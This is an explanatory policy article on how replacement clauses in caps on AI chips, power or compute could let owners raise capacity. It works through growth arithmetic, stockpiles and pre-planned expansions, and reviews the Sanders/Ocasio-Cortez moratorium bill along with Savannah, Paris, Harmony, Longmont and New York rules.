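# Replacement and substitution clauses in caps on AI chips, data centres and training compute

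## Why a cap on AI hardware needs a rule on replacement

A cap on AI hardware is a legal or agreed limit on the chips, data-centre capacity or computation that companies or countries may use for artificial intelligence. Chips fail and become outdated, so a cap needs a replacement clause, a rule on when an owner may retire a unit and put another in its place. The clause's wording matters because chips improve so quickly that a new unit can do several times the work of the old one. A limit of 100,000 chips set in 2026 will allow much more computation by 2031 if owners may replace old chips with newer ones.

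The hardware is mainly the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells its accelerators as graphics processing units (GPUs), and much of the published evidence on how long such chips last comes from three of its generations, the V100, the A100 and the H100. Owners install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links. Developers use them for training runs, long computations that adjust a model's internal settings using large amounts of data, and then for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. A training run for a large model occupies more than 10,000 chips for weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that passes data between chips, and several companies are racing to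 build single clusters of more than 100,000.

### Why caps are under discussion in 2026

AI companies believe they may soon automate their own research, and many of their employees are uneasy about it. In July 2026, 1,386 of these employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

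The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause now. The statement also does not mention chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, says the word "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, and it considers broad bans on new data centres poorly reasoned. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for domestic rules, none of which limits how many chips a company may own.

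So a hardware cap is only one reading of "pacing", but it has other support. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that the push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement and called outright for slower capability gains. The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement an international cap would need, were hostile. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, President Trump refused a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

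### Four quantities a cap can count

The simplest cap limits the number of chips. Inspectors can check it by counting them, but a chip from 2020 and a chip from 2026 count the same, even if the newer one is much faster.

A cap can instead limit the chips' total computing capacity. US export rules measure a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Analysts often use H100-equivalents, which express a chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's.

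Electrical power is the third candidate. A limit in megawatts applies to the whole site, cooling included, whatever chips stand inside.

The last option limits the computation in a training run rather than the hardware. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 60 days perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

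The effect of replacing old chips with new ones depends on what the cap limits. Under a cap on the number of chips, capacity rises while the count stays the same. Under a power limit, capacity also rises, because the new chips do more with each watt. Under a limit on processing performance, the owner must retire several old chips to make room for one new one, so capacity does not change. A limit on FLOP per training run does not restrict the stock of equipment, so an owner with faster chips can finish the same run sooner and then start another.

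The size of the effect depends on how fast chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and Fleming, 2026) covers the company's data-centre products from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the power consumption of a chip took about 15 years to double. At those rates, the work done per watt doubles roughly every 1.6 years. Memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because these quantities grow at such different rates, a cap on one of them leaves room for substitution, which means meeting a limit on one quantity by increasing another that the limit does not count.

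### Why owners replace chips, and how soon

Some chips break, and the best-known figure on this comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' memory another 72. These GPU and memory faults come to about nine events a year for every hundred chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains that this is not a 9% failure rate, though people often repeat it as one, because Meta counted stopped jobs, and a restart clears most memory errors without removing the chip.

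Zeoli uses Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, to estimate how often technicians replace chips. He counts six replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, which gives 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Six replacements is a very small sample. The machine was also used less heavily than a commercial training cluster. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) puts average utilisation at 51% for Delta's A100s and 41% for its H100s. Still, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) also reports a low failure rate in a quite different fleet, where one of 128 old V100s failed permanently in a year, along with two network cards and five ordinary processors. Some reported rates are higher, such as IBM's 2–5% a month for its AI clusters, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), but that figure does not separate accelerators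 from the rest of the hardware.

In a stock of 100,000 H100s, a rate of 0.82% means about 820 replacements a year, but an allowance based on the 9% figure would let the owner bring in 9,000.

Most chips leave service while they still work, usually because newer chips can do more computing with the same floor space and electricity. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Units bought later served for less time. Zeoli notes that failure was not the reason for retirement in either case. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years and then for lighter work for several more.

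Owners also have an accounting reason to replace chips. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a company that pays $40,000 for a chip, assumes a useful life of four years and books an expense of $10,000 a year. Once that life is over, the owner can scrap the chip without booking a loss.

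Investors and technology companies have argued publicly since November 2025 about how long a chip's accounting life should be. The investor Michael Burry estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they assumed their chips would last too long. He believes two to three years is realistic. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years based on experience, the National Law Review reported. During 2025, Amazon had shortened the accounting life of some servers, while Meta had lengthened that of its own to 5.5 years. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* attributes $2.6 billion of Meta's profit that year to the change. Sceptics noted that Nvidia had switched from releasing a new chip every 18 to 24 months to releasing one every year, and Fortune (2025) carried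 an estimate that a chip's economic life is closer to one or two years.

Market conditions in 2026 count against the shortest estimates of how long chips stay useful. One-year rental contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March, on Zeoli's figures, and a six-year-old A100 still rents for more than twice what it costs to run. In October Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using chips after writing them off (Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Scarcity explains much of this. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the tightest limit on expansion, and buyers who cannot get new chips keep their old ones. Rajgopal cautions that old chips that still work do not prove that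 the accounting is right.

All these service lives, however, come from a market without caps, where a company can buy new chips and keep the old ones running. A limit on the number of chips removes that option. Every A100 then takes up a place that a much faster chip could fill, so an owner who is free to replace it has a strong reason to retire it early, even if it still works perfectly. The seven to nine years seen in the cloud are therefore a poor guide to how quickly owners would replace their chips under a cap.

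### Three answers, and the case for and against replacement

A cap can forbid all replacement, so that the stock shrinks as chips fail. With H100s failing at 0.82% a year, this would be slow, and about 96,000 of 100,000 chips would remain after five years if the rate did not rise with age. Capacity would fall a good deal faster if the ban also covered ordinary processors and network cards, since only one of the eight permanent failures in the V100 cluster was a GPU.

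A second option is to let owners replace only failed units. Capacity then holds steady if the new unit matches the old, but matching units may be hard to find because manufacturers switch to newer models. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, the company shifted factory capacity to its next generation of chips, CNAS reports. An owner whose discontinued chip breaks needs a spare bought in advance, a second-hand unit or a newer, faster chip. The rule also gives owners a motive to declare failures, and the Llama 3 figures show how much room there is to dispute what counts as one.

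The most permissive answer is free replacement, in which an owner may retire any chip at any time and install another.

The first reason to allow at least some replacement is to keep existing services running. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez argues that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using today's exactly as they do now, but that is true only while the hardware running those models keeps working. Large training jobs are even more fragile, because one failed component can halt the whole computation. Cui and colleagues calculate that an operator would need 5% more hardware than the job itself requires to keep it available 99.9% of the time, so a cap without replacement, or without an allowance for spares, would constrain operators well before many chips had failed.

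Energy savings are a weaker argument for replacing chips than they first appear. A newer chip does the same work with far less electricity, but an owner short of computing capacity will be tempted to do more work with the same power instead of drawing less. Manufacturing the new chip also harms the environment. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) models the carbon emissions of AI servers over several years and assumes that nobody replaces the GPUs. It considers regular replacement only for a memory component that accounts for about 2.5% of the emissions from making the server.

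A replacement clause could also help win companies' consent to a cap. According to CNAS, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. A cap that barred them from ever replacing this equipment would meet fierce opposition, and a replacement clause is a comparatively small concession to offer them.

Allowing replacement is a small concession only if it does not undo the cap. At the pace Del Sozzo and Fleming measured, a chip five years newer performs about eleven times as many operations a second, so an owner could multiply capacity without exceeding the permitted number of chips. Rajgopal points out that owners cannot simply swap new chips for old ones, because the new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. These obstacles would slow the increase, but an owner can arrange all of that beforehand.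 In such a pre-planned expansion, the owner would order the chips, secure the power and time the retirements so that capacity could jump as soon as the clause allowed it.

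## How much growth a one-for-one rule allows

Under a one-for-one rule, an owner who retires a chip may install one new chip, however fast the new one is. Two numbers determine how much capacity this adds: r, the share of its chips that the owner replaces in a year, and k, the number of old chips whose work one new chip can do. Set the capacity of the original stock at 1. After a year the remaining old chips supply 1 − r and the new ones supply rk, so capacity is

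(1 − r) + rk = 1 + r(k − 1)

and has grown by r(k − 1). Once the owner has replaced every old chip, capacity stands at k times its starting level.

If a company owns 100,000 H100s, it might replace a quarter of them in the first year with chips that each do 2.5 times the work. It would then have 75,000 H100s and 25,000 new chips that do the work of 62,500 H100s. Its capacity would rise by 37.5%, to 137,500 H100-equivalents. If it replaced another 25,000 H100s each year, capacity would reach 175,000 in the second year, 212,500 in the third and 250,000 in the fourth.

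The value of 2.5 for k is the ratio of a Blackwell chip's speed to that of an H100, which is from the previous generation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from a chip research firm. The Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB300 system performs 2,500 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Nvidia advertises figures twice as high for both chips, which give the same ratio but apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

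The replacement rate of a quarter a year assumes a four-year service life, which a cap on the number of chips would tend to shorten. A one-for-one rule doesn't itself limit the rate. If the clause sets no minimum age for replacement, the company can swap all 100,000 chips at once and get the full 150% rise as fast as the manufacturer delivers.

The retired H100s still work, and if the clause has no rule for what happens to them, they can stay in use. If the company sells them to an owner outside the cap, total capacity is 250,000 H100-equivalents in new chips plus 100,000 in old ones, or 3.5 times the starting capacity. In general, capacity grows to 1 + k times its starting level, where k is the new chips' capacity divided by that of the chips they replace.

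### Growth over several generations

The example ends when the last H100 is replaced, but chips keep improving. Suppose the company replaces the oldest quarter of its stock every year with the best chip available. Once this pattern has settled, the stock has the same mix of ages every year, so its capacity grows at the rate at which chips improve. The share replaced each year no longer affects the growth rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that 16-bit performance improves by 36% a year across several manufacturers. Del Sozzo and Fleming's doubling time of 1.43 years for Nvidia's data-centre chips implies 62% a year.

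Slower replacement lowers capacity but not its growth rate. With growth of 36% a year, a stock that turns over every eight years has about 65% of the capacity of one that turns over every four. The slower stock stays 17 months behind.

A one-for-one rule would still hold growth to 36% or 62% a year, well below its present rate. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts the historical growth of American AI computing capacity at about threefold a year, or 200%.

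The reduction would be much smaller in the first year. If capacity triples in a year, that year's new chips supply twice as much computing as the whole existing stock. Replacing that stock with chips 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5 times its capacity in new chips, or about 15 months of deliveries at that rate. American owners could therefore replace four-fifths of their chips in the first year, which would raise capacity by 0.8 × 1.5, or 120%. The cap would slow growth sharply only after owners had replaced their old chips with the newest ones.

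The size of that gap depends on the kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, reached customers in volume about four years after the H100. Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four times the H100's figure, and at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly nine times the H100's figure. That is an improvement of 42% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 72% a year for 8-bit. Developers have learned to train and run models with shorter, less precise numbers, and Nvidia has designed its chips accordingly.

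Nvidia also projects that Rubin can train one very large model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell, although Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times as high. Nvidia sells these chips and chose the workload, but its projection shows why a ratio of peak speeds can understate k.

For a company replacing H100s in late 2026, 2.5 is a cautious figure. Most of what Nvidia sells is still Blackwell. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Rubin's share will rise, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, is due in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics.

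### The same company under a limit in megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the host processor, network and cooling, SemiAnalysis puts the figure at 1.37 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need 137 megawatts. A GB300 chip needs 2.12 kilowatts on the same basis. Under a 137-megawatt cap, the company can replace its H100s with about 64,600 GB300 chips, which have the computing capacity of about 160,000 H100s. Its capacity rises by about 60%, compared with 150% under the limit on the number of chips. If the company converts a quarter of its power in the first year, it gains about 15%.

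Only about half of this gain comes from the chip. The GB300 chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100 on twice the power, or 25% more work per watt. The rest comes from the equipment around it. Other components and cooling use almost half of an H100's 1.37 kilowatts, but about a third of the GB300's total. An owner under a power limit can therefore gain capacity by improving the cooling, without replacing any chips.

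The gain is larger with Rubin. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, so 137 megawatts would hold 54,800. Together they would do 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations as the original H100s and 4.8 times as many 8-bit operations. The comparison is rough because Nvidia assumes the site uses its power-management system. Nvidia also advertises that Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model outputs) per megawatt as the previous generation. This is again a projection, for one model and a demanding kind of service.

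Over many years, a power limit may slow growth hardly more than a limit on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the work done per watt doubles every two years, slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure for chip speed. The power limit looks tighter in the example because chip power doubled in roughly three years between Nvidia's H100 and GB300, compared with about 15 years on Del Sozzo and Fleming's long-run trend. If manufacturers keep making bigger chips that use more power, a limit in megawatts will restrict capacity more than a limit on the number of chips.

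### Processing performance, and the case of the H200

Under a cap on TPP, an H100 counts for about 15,800 (989 × 16) and a GB300 chip for 40,000 at 16 bits, so 39,600 GB300 chips can replace 100,000 H100s. Capacity for 16-bit work stays the same, but total capacity doubles if the retired H100s keep running outside the cap.

This result depends on which arithmetic the cap counts. A Rubin chip has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. If the cap counts only 16-bit operations, the company may install 24,700 Rubin chips, and its capacity for 8-bit work more than doubles. If the cap counts each chip at its highest value, the company may install 11,300, and its capacity for 16-bit work falls by more than half.

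The table shows the result after the company has replaced all 100,000 H100s. Capacity is 16-bit operations per second relative to the start, excluding any retired chips that still run elsewhere.

| What the cap limits | GB300 chips allowed | Capacity | Rubin chips allowed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 2.5 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
| Power (137 MW) | 64,600 | 1.6 | 54,800 | 2.2 |
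| TPP at 16 bits | 39,600 | 1.0 | 24,700 | 1.0 |
| TPP at each chip's highest value | 26,400 | 0.7 | 11,300 | 0.5 |

Counting each chip at its highest TPP still allows computing speed to grow, because the formula gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one. SemiAnalysis lists the chip in the GB200, the earlier Blackwell system, at 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4, so its TPP is 40,000 in every format. H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. If the company replaces its H100s with the permitted number of GB200 chips and its models work with 4-bit numbers, it can perform twice as many operations a second as the H100s did at 8 bits, with no change in TPP.

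Processing performance also leaves out memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia lists the same processing speeds and 700-watt maximum for both. Memory rises from 80 to 141 gigabytes, and bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that memory, rises from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists all-in power of 1.37 kilowatts, the same as for the H100. A company that swapped 100,000 H100s for 100,000 H200s would therefore report no increase in chips, megawatts or TPP.

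An operator that replaced each H100 with an H200 could run its AI services considerably faster, because the H200 has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Higher bandwidth shortens the wait. More memory lets the chip handle more users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Nvidia's preliminary figures show the H200 running Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, and GPT-3, a larger model, 1.6 times as fast. In the Llama test the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only eight, so much of the gain came from the extra memory. Training would gain less because it depends more on raw processing speed.

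Upgrades like this happen repeatedly within a chip generation. The GB300 has 278 gigabytes of usable memory per chip, up from 186 in the GB200, while its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are the same. But a company that moves to a new generation under a TPP cap ends up with fewer chips, and its total memory can fall. For example, 39,600 GB200 chips have about 8% less memory than 100,000 H100s.

### Growth that does not come from better chips

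The formula r(k − 1) assumes that an old chip stops working at the moment its replacement starts. In practice operators want to run both for a while, so that they can test the new machines and move customers across without an interruption. If each H100 runs for three months after its replacement has started, and the company spreads 25,000 replacements evenly over the year, about 6,250 surplus H100s are running on any given day, which is a modest addition. But if the company replaces everything at once with the same three-month overlap, it has 350,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter of a year, which is long enough for a large training run. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, compared with about 3 × 10²⁶ for the original stock.

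Stockpiles are another source of growth. A cap on installed capacity would not count chips in a warehouse, and their owner could install them the day the clause allowed it. Large companies already hold such stocks. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026), citing internal emails obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, expected $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion more each month. Some of the racks went into storage because the data centres had no power for them. Amazon defended the practice as sensible logistics, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the emails do not show that all the equipment is idle.

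The size of the industry's stockpile is uncertain. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) cites an estimate of $200–300 billion in stored or unpowered chips, but the estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI boom. Even a fraction of those chips would be enough to replace the 100,000 in the example many times over.

Owners can also retire units that were doing little or nothing. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s have broken down but are still in the racks, leaving a working capacity of 90,000 H100s. Replacing the broken chips with new ones raises capacity to the equivalent of 115,000 H100s, a gain of 28%, whereas the formula gives 15% for replacing one chip in ten. The difference arises mainly because removing a broken chip loses no capacity, so its replacement adds k rather than k − 1.

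Old chips that still work have a similar effect. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about an eighth as many as a GB300 chip. If a quarter of the company's 100,000 chips were A100s, it would retire those first, and its capacity would rise by 66% in the first year instead of 37.5%. A company that expects a cap to limit it to the number of chips it owns on a certain date can also buy old chips beforehand to replace later. Buying 50,000 second-hand A100s would add the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s at first, and 125,000 once the company had exchanged them for GB300 chips.

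Even the definition of "one chip" can change. Data Center Dynamics described Nvidia's coming Rubin rack as the NVL144, and Nvidia now sells it as the NVL72. Its performance is the same under both names, at 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia first counted each of the two large pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU, then went back to counting each package as one. Under a cap that relied on the manufacturer's count, the renaming would have doubled the number of racks an owner could install.

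### Preparing the jump in advance

A company that has made no preparations cannot use its full one-for-one allowance. Its site supplies 137 megawatts, and 100,000 GB300 chips need 212. Until it finds another 75 megawatts, it has to stop at 64,600 chips, or about 160,000 H100-equivalents, just as it would under a cap set in megawatts. It also has to rebuild the halls, since many H100 servers use air cooling and GB300 racks need liquid cooling.

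Construction takes far longer than chip delivery. Infobae reports that AWS projects in west Texas take two to three years. It also reports that electricians and plumbers are so scarce there that Amazon will have to build housing for workers. A company that starts building only when the clause takes effect would therefore see most of its growth years later.

A company that starts two or three years earlier can have the power, cooling and empty halls ready on the day. It then has only to obtain and install the chips. According to IBTimes UK, AWS and Nvidia plan to deploy two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028, or about 83,000 a month. At that rate, a buyer would receive 100,000 chips in about five weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's largest customers brought their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. Capacity could therefore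 grow from 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents in two or three months, or sooner if the chips were already in a warehouse.

Later rounds of replacement should be easier. Rubin uses the same type of rack as Blackwell, with minor changes to the cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. An owner that has rebuilt its halls for Blackwell will not have to rebuild them for Rubin, although each chip will need somewhat more power.

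Growth also depends on when the company retires its old chips. A clause might let it replace a quarter of its original chips each year and carry unused allowances forward. Suppose new chips do 2.5 times the work of an H100 in the first year and improve by 36% a year after that. If the company uses each allowance as it comes, it has 4.2 times its original capacity in the fourth year. If it waits and replaces everything in the fourth year, it has 6.3 times. By waiting, it would give up three years of growth, so an ordinary business would seldom choose to, but a government that wanted a sudden lead might.

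None of these preparations breaks a cap on installed chips, and each has an ordinary commercial reason. Amazon, for example, stores racks because chips are scarce and power is delayed. Under a cap, an outsider who saw the same warehouses and half-empty buildings could not tell from them alone whether the owner was planning a jump.

### What still limits the pace

The chip shortage that keeps old chips in service also slows their replacement. In January 2026 CNAS quoted the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, as saying that the company's most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Two of the main suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need had sold their entire output for the year. Demand still exceeded supply in November, when Nvidia reported $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers. A cap that forbade expansion would ease the shortage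 for anyone replacing chips, because most new chips now go into expansion and would become available as replacements.

Electricity is a firmer limit. Singh reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data-centre developers to be short 32 gigawatts of power through 2028, and The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. Gas turbines, grid connections and permits are in short supply. These shortages hold back owners who need extra power to fill their allowance of chips, but have little effect on an owner under a megawatt cap, who replaces H100s within the power the site already has.

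The cost of replacing old chips with new ones limits the largest companies least. SemiAnalysis estimates that a big cloud company pays $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100 and $2.31 for a GB300 chip. At those rates, replacing 100,000 H100s with GB300s would raise the annual cost from about $1 billion to $2 billion. Amazon, by comparison, plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. Smaller owners would find the extra billion harder to raise. But a cap would make each permitted place more valuable, so owners who could not afford new chips would have a reason to sell their places to someone who could, if the clause allowed it.

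## Bills and ordinances that freeze data centres

American lawmakers who want to slow the construction of AI data centres have mostly targeted buildings, permits and grid connections rather than chips. *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a September survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, counts moratorium bills in at least 15 states and more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions. These measures leave existing data centres and their chips in place. Whether the owners may replace those chips depends on a few words about upgrades, expansion or equipment.

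### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The strictest text is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would freeze AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws that expressly ended the freeze and addressed three subjects: government review of AI products, a share of AI's gains for workers, and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, the environment and local communities. The bill does not tie the end of the freeze to impact studies, although McGuireWoods describes the freeze as lasting until such studies are complete.

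The bill defines an AI data centre as all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, "such as server racks", on a single site or on connected sites under common control. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its use, if it has more than 20 megawatts of power and either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Nvidia's GB300 racks need liquid cooling, so any site above 20 megawatts that installs them would qualify.

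For these sites, the bill bans the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" data centres. It does not define "upgrading" either, so a regulator or a court would have to decide whether it covers replacing chips.

There is a good case that the ban on upgrading in Sanders's bill covers replacing old server racks with faster ones. The bill defines a data centre to include its equipment and server racks, so an owner who installs faster racks improves part of what the bill freezes. The ban also names existing centres and lists upgrading separately from construction. The bill's purpose supports this reading too. Its opening findings quote a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and putting faster chips in the same building would work against that aim.

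Much of the bill concerns building work, which supports a narrower reading. Its official title and the heading of the relevant section mention only the construction of new data centres. The laws that end the freeze must let communities approve or reject each upgrade, and must provide for apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which are union contracts for construction projects. These conditions apply more naturally to building a new hall than to delivering servers.

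Summaries of the bill are narrower than its text. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a ban on new data centres and on the "expansion" of existing ones. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on constructing or upgrading "all new AI data center projects", although the bill covers "new or existing" centres. Courts normally give the operative words of a law more weight than its title or a summary, so a change to faster chips probably counts as upgrading. An owner could still cite the narrower wording to contest that reading.

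The bill has no exemption for repairs, maintenance or replacement. If an H100 fails, its owner could presumably install another H100, because an identical chip is not an upgrade. Once identical chips become hard to find, the owner would have to install a newer one and hope that the government treated it as a repair. In practice, the bill comes close to a like-for-like rule, but it doesn't define how similar a replacement must be. It gives no way to tell whether an H200, which has the same processing speed as an H100 but much more memory, is an upgrade. It also gives no way to tell whether better cooling is an upgrade, though better cooling can free power for more chips.

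The bill also leaves unclear whether the freeze covers the conversion of older data centres built for ordinary computing. A 100-megawatt site with air-cooled racks that draw less than 20 kilowatts each is not an AI data centre under the bill unless its owner runs AI there at scale. If the owner replaced its equipment with GB300s, the government could argue that this was construction of a new AI data centre. The owner could respond that the building had been there for years and that the freeze did not apply to it when the work began.

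Enforcement would depend on the Secretary of Energy, who would have to publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter. The reports must cover water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, among other things, but need not give the number of chips, their model or their computing capacity. An owner who replaced chips but kept the same power supply could therefore report almost the same figures as before. The Secretary could discover the change through a subpoena or inspection and could make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

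It would place more limits on retired chips. Owners could not export them for AI use to countries without comparable laws, and adding them to an AI data centre in the United States would count as upgrading it.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 24 June. It has the same definition and ban, word for word, and it too lacks any exemption for repairs. Neither version is law, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists no action on either after its referral to committee. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its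 present term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Local rules on replacing equipment

Several local texts address replacement more directly. Savannah, Georgia, explicitly exempts it. According to The Current (2026), a local news site, the city council unanimously adopted a 155-day moratorium on 27 August 2026, and about 40 other municipalities in the state also have moratoriums. Savannah's moratorium should run until about the end of January 2027, and the council may extend it once, by up to 60 days.

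Until then, city staff may not accept or approve applications to build a data centre of 10 megawatts or more, or to expand an existing one to that size. They also may not approve converting a warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet into a data centre, however little power it would use.

The exemption covers routine maintenance, repair, interior modifications and "equipment replacement" in existing data centres, provided the work does not raise electrical capacity to 10 megawatts or more. The city determines capacity from design documents and utility applications rather than metered use. The owner of a 9-megawatt site can therefore repeatedly replace every chip with the fastest model on sale. A data centre already operating in a converted warehouse may not expand its floor area or electrical capacity at all, but its owner may still increase its computing capacity freely.

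Savannah guards more carefully against owners splitting a project to stay below the threshold. It adds together the capacity of data centres that are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure or have a common owner, and a 25% stake is enough for common ownership. Two 9-megawatt sites owned by one company would therefore count as one 18-megawatt site.

Data-centre rules written for the City of Paris, Texas, whose adoption is unconfirmed, set out which later changes to an approved data centre may need a fresh review. Under the rules, replacing equipment with "substantially equivalent equipment" is not a material change, and neither are repairs or software updates.

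That definition gives no measure of equivalence. It lists equivalent replacement among activities that do not increase or significantly alter "operational impacts", and the city is concerned about impacts on utilities, emergency services, public health and the environment. An official applying the rule would naturally compare power, heat, water and noise, so a new chip could pass even if it computed 2.5 times as fast as the old one.

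The Paris rules could restrict new chips through one term, "operational intensification", which they define as an increase in electrical demand, cooling capacity, "equipment density" or similar characteristics that may affect neighbours or public infrastructure. GB300 racks use more power per square metre than older H100 racks, so installing them could increase a hall's density even if the site's total demand stayed level. The owner's best argument would be that this change has no effect on neighbours or public infrastructure.

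In Minnesota, the City of Harmony's *Draft Harmony Data Center Ordinance* (2026) would require a permit for any expansion that increases electrical demand, floor area or "infrastructure capacity". In a zoning rule, the last phrase more likely refers to pipes, cables and substations than to computing capacity.

Longmont, Colorado, has adopted an ordinance that caps the energy consumption of data centres at 5% of regional grid capacity, according to McGuireWoods. Like any power limit, it allows more computing if hardware becomes more efficient.

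### New York and Texas

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which tells the state's environment department to put on hold applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The hold lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centres' environmental impact. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) gives a 12-month deadline for that study, but *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds no deadline in the order. Both law firms agree that local permits continue as normal.

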